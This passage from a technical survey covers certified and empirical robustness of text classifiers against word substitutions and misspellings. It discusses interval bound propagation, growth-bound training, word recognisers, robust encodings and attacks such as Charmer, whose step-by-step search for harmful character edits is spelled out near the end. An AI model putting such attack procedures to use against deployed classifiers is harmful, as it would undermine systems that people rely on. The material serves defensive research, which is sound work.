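IBP certifies the text at δ = 1 but fails to certify it at δ = 2, although the classifier labels all four texts correctly. "Great film" and "great movie" both leave "positive" ahead by 0.5, so the second edit doesn't reduce the margin further. The bound still loosens, partly because stretching has doubled the width of the interval for a. The corner (1.2, 1.0) represents a word twice as far from "superb" as "great" is, but the allowed substitutions include no such word.

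The final comparison makes the bound even looser. The positive score reaches its lower limit of 2.2 only if a is 2.2, while the negative score reaches its upper limit of 2.9 only if a is 3.8, and no text can give a both values. Subtracting the scores before applying the limits avoids this error. The lead is then 0.5a + b − 1, and its lower limit at δ = 2 is 0.1, which is positive and therefore enough for a certificate. In a deeper network, the same error arises between hidden layers, and subtracting the final scores cannot remove it there.

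### Training a network to have tight limits

Huang and colleagues also use the limits in training. For each training text they build a pessimistic set of scores, with the correct label at its lower limit and every other label at its upper limit, and minimise

training loss = κ × loss(actual scores) + (1 − κ) × loss(pessimistic scores)

The weight κ starts at 1, which is normal training, and falls steadily to 0.25. In the example at δ = 2, the actual scores of 3.0 and 1.9 give a cross-entropy loss of 0.29, and the pessimistic scores of 2.2 and 2.9 give 1.10. With κ at 0.25, the total is 0.90, and most of it comes from the width of the intervals, so training narrows them.

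The pessimistic loss is never below the true worst-case loss, so if training makes it small, no allowed edit can cause a large loss. The loss that adversarial training reduces can be below the true worst-case loss, so a harmful edit can go undetected even when that loss is small.

The table gives the results in percent, with up to three edits on SST and two on AG News.

| Classifier | Clean, normal training | Clean, IBP training | Exhaustive, IBP training | Exhaustive, adversarial training |
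|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters | 79.8 | 74.2 | 73.1 | 25.8 |
| SST words | 84.8 | 81.7 | 76.5 | 74.6 |
| AG News characters | 89.5 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 81.6 |

IBP training lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 to 5.6 points, but the two character models then lost only 0.5 and 1.1 points when the adversary could choose the worst typos. HotFlip also became an accurate test of these models, since accuracy under its attack matched exhaustive accuracy to the first decimal place. For the AG News model, certified accuracy was also very close to exhaustive accuracy, and computing it took the equivalent of running the model twice per item.

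### Why characters gained so much more than words

On SST, IBP training beat adversarial training by 47.3 points for the character model, or about 860 test sentences. For the word model, the difference was 1.9 points, or about 35 sentences, which could be due to chance. The word model had little left to gain after adversarial training, because its exhaustive accuracy was already within about ten points of its clean accuracy, while the character model's was still 53 points below.

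Huang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the size of the perturbation space. A search that examines a few edited texts at each training step has a reasonable chance of finding the harmful ones among a few thousand synonym variants, but not among more than a million misspellings. IBP covers every variant at once, so its advantage should grow with the size of the space.

The embeddings probably also contributed. In the character models, IBP training can move the embeddings of a letter and its permitted replacement closer together until a typo barely changes the input. The word model's embeddings are fixed, so training can only make the later layers less sensitive to the difference between two synonyms. This would explain why the word model still lost 5.2 points to the worst substitutions while the character model lost 1.1. Huang and colleagues did not fix the character embeddings to test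 this explanation.

### Why ordinary models can hardly be certified

The same calculation works on any network of this kind, but it certifies very little unless the network was trained for it. Huang and colleagues suspected that the distances between embeddings were the reason. If two synonyms lie far apart, the region between them is large and the intervals start out wide.

They tested this with the counter-fitted GloVe embeddings mentioned earlier, which are adjusted using word pairs from PPDB, the source of the permitted substitutions, and from the dictionary database WordNet. Certified accuracy rose most, by 33.2 points, for the normally trained model with one substitution. The IBP-trained model also improved in both certified and exhaustive accuracy.

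Wide starting intervals make the bounds loose, and the interval rule loosens them further by ignoring how hidden units move together. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input that lies between 1 and 2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the interval rule gives −1 to 1 because it adds the half-widths. Normal training produces many such cancelling paths because nothing in its loss discourages them.

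Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, measured how much IBP overestimates the lead that small recurrent classifiers of film reviews could lose under tiny changes to every embedding. In normally trained networks, IBP's bound on the loss was 508 to 178,000 times a first-order approximation of the true maximum. After certified training, it was 1.65 to 2.01 times as large.

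Convolutional networks also make the bound looser, because the method computes a separate interval for each position of the sliding window after the first layer. Three typos can affect at most 15 of the 31 window positions in "you 've seen them a million times .", but the method lets all 31 take their worst values together, as if a different set of three typos could be chosen for each position. The average over positions therefore includes harm that no allowed text could cause.

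A certified accuracy near zero is therefore weak evidence that a normally trained model is fragile. Xie and Alanwar found that IBP certified no reviews for a normally trained Mamba network, a recurrent design with fixed-size memory. Word-substitution attacks reduced the network's accuracy to about 50%, so its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to about 50%.

### Letting every word change at once

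Jia and colleagues set no limit on the number of edits, so the objection to a box no longer applies. The proof must now cover every combination of substitutions, and a box contains them all. For each word, they take the embeddings of the word and its permitted substitutes and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. For example, if the first coordinate is 0.2 for a word and 0.5 and −0.1 for its two substitutes, the interval is −0.1 to 0.5. These intervals form a box for each word, and together the boxes cover all 10³¹ variants of the median IMDB review.

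The substitutes are a word's nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space. A language model, a program that estimates how probable a sequence of words is, then scores the original word and the substitute, each with the six words on either side. A substitute is kept only if it lowers the log probability by no more than five. This filter is used only at test time. The network is trained to be robust to every neighbour, so that it does not adapt to one language model's scores.

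A more drastic defence would give a word and all its neighbours the same embedding, so that substitutions would not change the network's input. Jia and colleagues found that this would destroy too much information. Because neighbours have neighbours of their own, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would share one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They instead put a trainable layer between the fixed GloVe embeddings and the boxes. A box fits some arrangements of points better than others, and the layer can rearrange the embeddings before the boxes are drawn. Without the layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, no convolutional network they trained exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on a two-label task. Robust training made the boxes narrower than the original GloVe ones for 78.2% of words with substitutes, compared with 54.5% under normal training.

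They also extended the interval rules beyond convolutional networks. An LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word, multiplies pairs of internal values to control what it retains. The smallest and largest possible products of two intervals are among the four products of their endpoints, so multiplying a value between −1 and 2 by one between 3 and 4 gives a result between −4 and 8. Attention layers, which weight words by their relevance to one another, use softmax to turn scores into shares that sum to one. A word's share is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits.

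The tests used 1,000 IMDB reviews and all 9,824 sentence pairs in the SNLI test set. For each SNLI pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the adversary may change only the second sentence. Attack accuracy is measured with a genetic algorithm, which keeps 60 edited versions of a text and alters and combines them for 40 rounds. Each cell below gives attack accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent.

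| Task and model | Normal training | Data augmentation | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, average of word embeddings | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional network | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, sum of word embeddings | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

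For the IBP-trained convolutional network on IMDB, worst-case accuracy over a set of texts too large to enumerate lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. Computing the certificates, which give the lower bound, took five seconds, while the genetic attack, which gives the upper bound, took more than three hours.

These results also help to explain the small gain for words in Huang and colleagues' experiment. IBP training beat data augmentation by 32 to 40 points of accuracy under attack on IMDB, but by only 3 to 7 points on SNLI, where the sentences are much shorter. Both comparisons used only word edits, so the difference between words and characters cannot be the cause. Data augmentation trains on a sample of the edited texts, which works tolerably when there are few combinations of edits and poorly when there are many. Jia and colleagues tried up to 64 augmented copies of each IMDB review and still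 did not come close to the robustness of IBP training.

Against the IBP-trained convolutional network, the genetic attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed. Against the normally trained network, it sometimes needed 15 changes, so allowing more edits kept producing more errors. IBP training had largely removed the harm that accumulates over many small substitutions. The IBP-trained network also had low confidence on most of the texts it still got wrong. Before the attack, it had given the correct label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of those cases, compared with 92% for the normally trained network.

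Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB, and from 83% to 79% for the simpler SNLI model. The IMDB network reached only 86% on its own training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest this may be because the limits are looser than necessary or the loss is difficult to minimise.

Words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary have no substitutes, so a network can get its predictions certified by relying on those words and ignoring the rest. To prevent this, they also deleted all such words from the IMDB reviews before classification.

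### Limiting slopes and curvature

Two more recent methods control how quickly a network's output can change as its input moves. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a Growth Bound Matrix M. Its entry M_ij is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input coordinate j, in absolute value, at every possible input. If a substitution moves coordinate j by d_j, then output i can change by at most

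Σ_j M_ij |d_j|

Training adds the sum of M's entries to the usual loss, which encourages the network's output to change less when its input changes. Bouri and Saoud derive M for LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a recurrent design whose memory changes by a fixed linear rule. For convolutional networks and S4, the entries follow directly from the weights. For LSTMs, computing the entries requires interval calculations on the internal values, but one epoch of training on IMDB with an LSTM that reads in both directions took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for IBP.

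Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB. This is an attack accuracy, measured under the word-substitution attack PSO, not the share of reviews proven robust. Another attack lowered the same convolutional network's accuracy to 76.3%.

The LSTM matrix would not be enough for a proof anyway, because it covers only the last step in each reading direction, and the effect of replacing an earlier word passes through every step in between. The method's clearer benefit is accuracy on unedited reviews, where the convolutional network scored 90.2% and an IBP-trained one scored 81.7%. Under the genetic attack, they scored 76.6% and 76.0%.

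Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on curvature, the rate at which the slopes themselves change. Their Smooth Growth Bound Tensor T has an entry for each output and each pair of input coordinates, and training keeps these entries small as well. The new limit on the change in output i is

Σ_j M_ij |d_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk |d_j| |d_k|

This certificate is no tighter than the one from the Growth Bound Matrix. The entries of M already bound the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second can only loosen it. Curvature would tighten the guarantee if the first sum used the actual slopes at the original text, which may be much smaller than their maximum. Any benefit from the tensor must therefore come from its effect on training.

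The reported gains are hard to compare with earlier results because the accuracies are calculated over different sets of texts. Bouri and colleagues report a certified robust accuracy of 90.7% for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions on ten topics. This is again accuracy under the PSO attack, counting only texts that the network labelled correctly before the attack. The network's clean accuracy was 63.3%, so it labelled about 57% of all test texts correctly under attack. The corresponding figure for the Growth Bound Matrix was 67.3%, measured on randomly chosen test texts. When both methods are measured over all test texts, the apparent gain of 23.4 points becomes a loss of about ten. On IMDB, the network that reads in both directions scored 92.4% under PSO with the tensor, or about 82% of all reviews, compared with 84.3% without it.

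The tensor applies to LSTMs and to convolutional networks with smooth activation functions. A network built from ReLU units and maximum operations has zero curvature almost everywhere, so the added term has nothing to reduce. The same is true of a linear memory such as S4's.

### Depth, architecture and length

Interval limits loosen with every layer, so Huang and colleagues kept their networks shallow. If each layer tripled the width of the intervals relative to the values that matter, twelve layers would multiply it by 531,441. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable IBP result for BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with depth.

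Recurrent networks have a similar problem as the text goes on, because each word adds another step to the calculation. In Jia and colleagues' IMDB tests, the LSTM had the lowest certified accuracy of the three IBP-trained models. Xie and Alanwar traced the cause in normally trained LSTMs and a simpler relative, the GRU. On a typical review, the effect of a changed word fades as the network processes later words, but the intervals that bound this effect widen. When the changed word was 128 or more words from the end, IBP could not certify even a tiny change to its embedding.

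Interval bounds stay tighter in recurrent designs such as Mamba and minGRU, which update each memory value separately by multiplying it by a number between zero and one. Xie and Alanwar trained small minGRU networks with IBP on IMDB, using word lists built much like those of Jia and colleagues. The networks averaged 83.7% clean accuracy and about 75% certified accuracy on the reviews alone. These figures are close to those of the 2019 convolutional network, although the word lists and test conditions differ. The networks have two layers and no pretraining, so IBP has still not produced comparable results on the deep pretrained models now in general use.

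Stretching the single edits works because each substitution changes only the coordinates of the character or word it replaces. In a model that reads subword tokens, substituting one letter can change the number of tokens and shift every token after it. Insertions and deletions cause the same shift in character and word models, so none of these methods covers those edits.

Xie and Alanwar partly relax the requirement of a fixed length. Their certificate covers a review preceded by any number of copies of a given passage, with synonym substitutions allowed throughout, and it held for 72.2% of reviews with the minGRU networks. It does not cover words inserted into the review itself.

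## The same misspellings against word, character and subword models

Huang and colleagues tested the word model with synonyms and the character model with typos, so the edits or the models could have caused the gap in robustness. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested word, character and subword models with the same misspellings. The word model lost the least accuracy, even though a word model usually cannot recognise a misspelt word.

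### One adversary, four input formats

The adversary may swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a letter next to it on the keyboard. A swap counts as one edit here, although its Levenshtein distance is two. The adversary may not change the first or last letter of a word, or edit stop words or words of fewer than four letters. These rules draw on psychological research showing that people can still read words whose inner letters are jumbled. Human readers recognised the original sentiment in 48 of 50 edited reviews that had fooled a classifier, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews.

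All four classifiers label SST sentences as positive or negative. Three are BiLSTMs, LSTMs that read a text in both directions. The word model looks up one embedding per word, the character model builds each word's representation by running a separate BiLSTM over its letters, and the combined model joins the two representations. The fourth classifier is BERT, a much larger network that was pretrained on general text and reads subword tokens.

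The table gives accuracy in percent without any defence. "Any one" and "any two" mean the adversary may choose among the four kinds of edit.

| Model reads | No edit | One swap | One drop | One key | One addition | Any one | Any two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Words and characters | 80.5 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
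| Characters | 70.3 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 46.2 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

One well-chosen edit cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. In one review, changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" changed the prediction for "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" from positive to negative. BERT was the most accurate of the four models on clean text, but after one edit it fell 12.8 points behind the simple word model. One edit also cut the character model's accuracy by more than half and the word model's by about a quarter.

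Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit to get the one-edit figures. For two edits they used a greedy search, which keeps the single edit that leaves the classifier least confident in the correct label, then tries every edit to the remaining words. For a sentence with ten editable words and 250 misspellings of each, the greedy search needs at most 2,500 + 2,250 = 4,750 runs of the classifier, while testing every pair would take 45 × 250² = 2,812,500. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) put the average number of texts within this two-edit budget at about five million per review.

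The computation needed for the greedy search grows linearly with sentence length, while testing every pair takes computation that grows with the square of the length. But the greedy search, like HotFlip's beam search, can miss harmful combinations, so the two-edit figures are only upper limits on worst-case accuracy.

### Why an unknown word can do less harm than a misspelt one

An adversary who edits "beautiful" under these rules has six possible swaps, seven drops, 201 distinct additions of a letter from a to z, and a few dozen keyboard substitutions. A character model receives each misspelling as a different input. A word model replaces nearly all of them with the same "unknown word" symbol because they aren't in its vocabulary, so about 250 misspellings give the adversary little more than one new sentence to try. The exceptions are misspellings that form another word, such as "pace",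 which results from dropping the l in "place".

The results for each kind of edit support this explanation, which matches the one Ebrahimi and colleagues gave. There are far more possible additions than swaps, and additions lowered the character model's accuracy much more, to 33.8% compared with 53.6% for swaps. The word model's accuracy differed much less, at 60.0% under additions and 64.3% under swaps, as expected if most edits of either kind produce the same symbol.

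BERT's tokenizer rarely needs an unknown symbol, because it splits unfamiliar words into fragments. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) show that the tokenizer keeps "nature" as one token but splits "natuee" into "nat", "ue" and "e", and "rathee", a misspelling of "rather", into "rat" and "hee". The embeddings of these pieces have little to do with the intended word. An adversary can try misspellings until one produces pieces that push the classifier towards the wrong label.

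The greedy search probably overstates the accuracy of the character and subword models at two edits. In the ten-word example, a word model that turns every misspelling into the unknown symbol has 45 possible two-edit inputs, and the search tries up to nine of them, or a fifth. For a character model, it tries fewer than one in a thousand of the possible two-edit inputs.

### Sensitivity

Pruthi and colleagues measure this freedom with a quantity they call sensitivity, the share of the adversary's edits that reach the classifier as distinct inputs. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the misspelt versions of a sentence s. Let W be a program that tries to correct the spelling before classification, and let V convert its output into the units that the classifier reads. Then

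sensitivity = average over sentences s of [number of distinct inputs among V(W(s₁)), …, V(W(sₙ))] / n

Without correction, W leaves the text unchanged. If a word model is given ten different misspellings of "beautiful", none of them in the vocabulary, it receives the unknown symbol each time. That is one distinct input out of ten, so its sensitivity is 10%. A character model receives ten distinct inputs, so its sensitivity is 100%.

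Sensitivity cannot fall below 1/n, where n is the number of possible edits of a given kind. For "beautiful", the minimum is 17% for swaps and 0.5% for additions, although additions do more damage. Sensitivities are therefore comparable only under the same rules for edits.

Sensitivity alone does not determine robustness either. The combined model and the character model both receive every misspelling as a distinct input, but after one edit the combined model was 56.6% accurate and the character model 32.6%. The combined model may rely mostly on its word embeddings, so that changes in its character half have little effect on the answer. The character model was also the weakest classifier on clean text, which may explain some of its losses.

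### What the unknown symbol costs

The word model has low sensitivity because it discards misspelt words. After one edit to "beautiful", its input becomes "a triumph, relentless and [unknown] in its downbeat darkness". If a review's sentiment depends on one adjective, an adversary can remove it by misspelling that adjective. This probably explains most of the word model's 20.6-point loss. An accidental typo also erases the word, even when a character model could have identified it.

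Kumar and colleagues compared whole words with subwords as input to BERT, on a task that scores how similar two sentences are. When a tenth of the characters were replaced at random by those on neighbouring keys, the correlation with human scores was 0.41 for whole words and 0.65 for subwords. The comparison puts whole words at a disadvantage, because BERT had been trained on subwords and many correctly spelt words were missing from its vocabulary. Even on clean text, the correlation was only 0.69 for whole words, against 0.89 for subwords.

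Reading small units can help a model handle typos that were not chosen to cause errors. *ByT5* (2021) compares a model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters, with mT5, a similar subword model. mT5 lost more performance under every kind of noise tested. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) also reports that byte-level models handled altered text better than a subword model, without training on misspellings.

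In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers. On English questions with typos and similar noise, the byte-level model lost 14% of its accuracy, barely less than the average of 15%. The most robust model across all the tests used TokenMonster, a tokenizer that limits how many different token sequences can represent the same word. Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that this consistency explains the result. If so, consistency plays a role similar to low sensitivity. There was a similar tradeoff, since this model also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions, 76% against an average of 84%.

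### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

Pruthi and colleagues wanted to give the classifier few distinct inputs without losing the misspelt word. They used a separate network, the word recogniser, which reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position, and the classifier then reads these predictions. The recogniser needs only ordinary text for training, because a program can misspell the words for the network to restore. One recogniser can therefore serve several classifiers.

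The design comes from *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016). It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them. "University" becomes U, y and a count of two i's and one each of e, n, r, s, t and v. Swapping inner letters doesn't change this representation. In the paper's tests, the network restored 99% of words with jumbled inner letters and 97% of words with an added letter, but only 86% of words with a missing letter, because deletion loses information. For example, "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss".

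Those tests covered only words in the recogniser's vocabulary. Pruthi and colleagues also had to deal with words outside it, for which the network predicts "unknown". Their main recogniser learned from the SST reviews and can output 10,000 words. When it predicts "unknown", the system uses one of three fallbacks:

- Pass-through leaves the word as the adversary wrote it.
- The neutral fallback replaces it with a word such as "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
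- The background fallback consults another recogniser, trained on a larger collection of film reviews with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

The next table compares defences for BERT, again in percent. After the Deadline is a freely available spelling corrector. Data augmentation used random misspellings, and adversarial training used misspellings that had caused BERT to misclassify text.

| Defence | No edit | One swap | One drop | One key | One addition | Any one | Any two |
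|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 46.2 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Data augmentation | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.7 | 57.7 | 43.6 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 50.0 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline | 89.0 | 84.5 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, neutral fallback | 88.3 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

After one swap, drop or addition, accuracy was 88.3%, 81.1% and 78.0% with the recogniser, and 69.2%, 63.6% and 50.0% with adversarial training. The recogniser kept accuracy at the clean level after one or two swaps because it treats a swapped word the same as the original. Adversarial training produced a low error on the training texts but did not generalise to misspellings of new words. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that a network learns spelling more directly by learning to restore words than by learning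 to label reviews.

Results with the recogniser also show that much of the original difference between the models came from their inputs. Without it, one edit of any kind lowered the four classifiers' accuracy by 21 to 45 points. With the recogniser and its neutral fallback, the drop was 13 to 18 points, and BERT's went from the largest of the four to the smallest.

### Why the most accurate recogniser was not the most robust

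The background fallback made the fewest mistakes in restoring words, but the neutral fallback usually protected the classifier better. Extending the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main recogniser restores seven of the ten misspellings of "beautiful" and predicts "unknown" for the other three.

With pass-through, a character or subword model receives four distinct inputs, "beautiful" and three different misspellings. A word model receives only two, because it maps all three misspellings to its unknown symbol. With the neutral fallback, every model receives either "beautiful" or "a". If the background recogniser restores one of the three misspellings and guesses two different wrong words for the others, it restores eight words out of ten, more than either alternative, but gives the adversary three distinct inputs.

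The measured sensitivities follow the same order. The error column gives the percentage of words the recogniser got wrong when every eligible word had a random misspelling.

| Fallback | Words wrong per 100 | Sensitivity, word model (%) | Sensitivity, other models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 11.3 | 30.3 |
| Neutral | 10.6 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Background | 6.9 | 13.1 | 14.7 |

Accuracy with any one edit was as follows, in percent.

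| Fallback | Words | Words and characters | Characters | Subwords (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 63.2 | 61.5 | 51.6 | 68.0 |
| Neutral | 63.2 | 61.5 | 55.2 | 75.0 |
| Background | 59.6 | 59.4 | 53.6 | 73.0 |

For the word model, the background fallback had the highest sensitivity and the lowest accuracy under attack. For the character model and BERT, pass-through had the highest sensitivity and the lowest accuracy. The combined model did not follow this pattern, since it was as accurate under attack with pass-through as with the neutral word, even though pass-through had much higher sensitivity.

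Low sensitivity may also not be the only reason the neutral fallback succeeds. A wrong output from the background recogniser may be a word with strong sentiment, while "a" has almost none. The error rate is also an average over random misspellings, so a recogniser with a low rate can still fail on the few words that decide the label, and an adversary needs only one misspelling that it handles badly.

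The differences between fallbacks are small enough for chance to matter. With After the Deadline, the word model scored 55.6% when the adversary could only add a letter and 55.8% when it could use any of the four edits. The second score should not be higher if both were measured on the same sentences. Some columns may come from smaller samples, as Pruthi and colleagues' published code has an option to test only 200 sentences. Chance alone could produce a difference of several points in a sample that small.

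The best fallback also depends on the task. When BERT judged whether 200 pairs of sentences were paraphrases, two edits lowered its accuracy from 89.0% to 31.0%. Pass-through kept it at 81.5% and the neutral fallback at 82.5%, a difference of two pairs. But the neutral fallback lowered accuracy on clean text to 84.0%, because it replaced correctly spelt names that the recogniser did not know, and names often matter when comparing sentences. Correction can also erase deliberate spellings. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) point out in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* that writers lengthen words such as "wow" for emphasis, which is useful evidence of sentiment.

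All these results assume that the adversary does not edit short words or the first or last letter of any word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later defeated the recogniser by dropping those limits.

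## Mapping misspellings to one form, and attacks that widen the allowed edits

A word recogniser predicts the intended word from its context, so one misspelling can lead to different predictions in different sentences. Finding every output an adversary could cause requires running the recogniser on every misspelling. Jones and colleagues replaced these predictions with a fixed table that assigns one code to each group of similar words and their misspellings. The classifier receives only the codes. This discards a lot of information, but it allows worst-case accuracy to be calculated exactly, even when the adversary may misspell every word.

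The adversary may make one edit per word: add a lower-case letter, drop a letter, replace one with any other letter, or swap two neighbours. The first and last letters must stay as they are. A word of n letters (three or more, with no double letters) then has 25(n − 1) + 1 distinct additions, n − 2 drops, 25(n − 2) replacements and n − 3 swaps. That makes 77 misspellings for "the" and for "was", 181 for "movie" and 389 for "miserable". Counting the correct spellings too, "the movie was miserable" has

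78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320

versions. The average SST review has about 10⁹⁷, compared with five million when the adversary may edit only two words.

### Grouping words that share a misspelling

Jones and colleagues explain the table with five words: "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". The string "aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing. Similarly, "aet" fits both "at" and "abet", "abot" fits "abet" and "about", and "abrut" fits "about" and "abrupt". If any two words that share a misspelling must have the same code, all five end up in one group. The classifier would then be unaffected by any misspelling, but it could not tell "at" from "abrupt". Giving each word its own code would preserve the differences, but it would let the adversary choose among several codes for most of the words.

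A compromise is to put "at", "aunt" and "abet" in one group and "about" and "abrupt" in another. A misspelling that fits several words takes the code of the most frequent one. The only misspellings that fit words in both groups are "abut", "abot", "abeut" and "aboet". Each could be "abet" or "about", and all four take the code of "about". An adversary can therefore produce two codes by editing "abet", but only one by editing any of the other four words.

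"At about" has 27 × 182 = 4,914 spellings, and the classifier receives the same input for all of them. Adding "abet" raises the number of spellings to 638,820 and the number of distinct inputs to two, so running the classifier twice is enough to check whether any of these spellings changes the label.

In practice the code is the most frequent word in the group, so BERT can still use what it learned in pretraining. BERT would receive "at" wherever the text has "aunt". A string that fits no word in the table becomes BERT's symbol for a hidden word.

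### Stability and fidelity

The full table covers 100,000 common English words, and the grouping has to balance two aims. Let ρ(w) be the frequency of word w in ordinary text, and let B(w) be the set of codes that w can take under the permitted edits. Then

stability = −Σ ρ(w) × |B(w)|

which is highest when every word has a single code. Fidelity measures how well the codes keep words apart. Each word has its own vector, with a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, and each code has the average of its words' vectors, weighted by frequency. Fidelity is minus the sum, over all words, of ρ(w) times the squared distance between the word's vector and its code's vector.

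The definition implies that merging two words with frequencies p and q lowers fidelity by 2pq/(p + q). If both make up 5% of a text, the loss is 0.05. If one makes up 5% and the other 0.01%, the loss is about 0.0002. Merging a rare word into a common one lowers fidelity only slightly because the classifier learns to treat the code as the common word and misinterprets it only when the rare word occurs.

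The algorithm starts with every word in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose union most improves γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability, and stops when no merger helps. Setting γ to 0 merges all linked words, as in the single group of five above, and setting it to 1 leaves every word separate. On SST, clean accuracy rose with γ, but so did the gap between clean and worst-case accuracy, so worst-case accuracy rose at first and then fell. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3, which gave the best worst-case accuracy on SST's development data, and used the same table for every task.

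### Exact accuracy with a misspelling in every word

The tests used six classification tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks that includes SST. The figures are percentages. In the "edited" columns, the first three rows give accuracy under attack, and the last two give exact worst-case accuracy.

| System | Six tasks, clean | Six tasks, edited | SST, clean | SST, edited |
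|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 86.2 | 6.6 | 93.8 | 8.7 |
| BERT trained on random misspellings | 83.1 | 12.2 | 92.2 | 17.1 |
| BERT behind a word recogniser | 78.2 | 35.3 | 89.6 | 53.2 |
| BERT with codes, all linked words merged | 72.7 | 70.0 | 80.6 | 80.1 |
| BERT with codes, balanced groups | 76.1 | 71.3 | 83.1 | 80.7 |

BERT kept at least 36 points more accuracy with the balanced codes than with the recogniser. The true difference is probably larger, because the beam search used to attack the first three systems tried only a few misspellings per word. The second row shows data augmentation, which is a weaker defence than adversarial training. Jones and colleagues did not use gradient-based adversarial training on BERT, because it works only when the number of subword tokens stays fixed, and a misspelling can change that number.

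Computing the exact figures was practical because the codes leave so few inputs to test. For 66% of SST reviews, every permitted misspelling gave the same sequence of codes. On RTE, a small task of judging whether one passage implies another, this was true of only 25% of texts. Most texts in both sets had fewer than nine sequences. About one text in 11,000 across the six tasks had more than 10,000 sequences, and the researchers counted those texts as errors without testing them.

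They could also calculate how accuracy falls as the adversary is allowed to edit more words. On every task, it stopped falling at four words. The curve flattened there because there were no more errors to find, whereas HotFlip's curve in the 2019 experiments flattened because the search missed errors.

The codes lowered clean accuracy by 10.1 points on average. The loss was 15.5 points on MNLI, which has the same sentence-pair task as SNLI and where a small difference in wording can decide the answer. Much of this loss comes from the wide range of permitted edits. When the adversary could only rearrange a word's inner letters, a code could consist of the first letter, the sorted inner letters and the last letter, which no such rearrangement changes. Clean and worst-case accuracy were then both 81.4%, while an attack cut undefended BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%.

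### Charmer: any character, anywhere

Abad Rocamora and colleagues argued in 2024 that these defences owed their success to the rules on the adversary. Their attack, Charmer, may insert, delete or substitute any character that occurs in the dataset, including spaces and punctuation. It needs the classifier's scores but no gradients, and it works as follows:

1. Divide a text of L characters into the 2L + 1 slots used earlier to count character edits. Write a space into each slot in turn and run the classifier on the result. If the slot already holds a space, delete it instead.
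2. Keep the 20 slots where this test did the most harm.
3. Try every character of the alphabet, and a deletion, in each of those slots.
4. Keep the single most harmful text. If the classifier mislabels it, stop. Otherwise return to step 1 with the new text, up to a limit of ten edits, or 20 on AG News.

Harm here means the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right label, so a positive value means the classifier is wrong. Step 1 runs again after every edit because one edit can change which positions matter.

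For "you 've seen them a million times .", with 35 characters and an alphabet of 55, Charmer's first edit takes 71 runs to rank the slots and 20 × 56 = 1,120 to fill them. The total of 1,191 is a little under a third of the 3,869 texts within one edit. The gap widens quickly with more edits, because each one adds a nearly constant number of runs to Charmer's total but multiplies the number of possible texts. Two edits take Charmer at most 2,384 runs, while exhaustive testing would need several million. Three edits take it at most 3,579, against billions.

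Narrowing the search this way can miss harmful edits. A slot where a space does little harm may still be where a different character would do the most harm. Charmer, like HotFlip, can also miss edits that do harm only in combination.

### When greedy search is provably good

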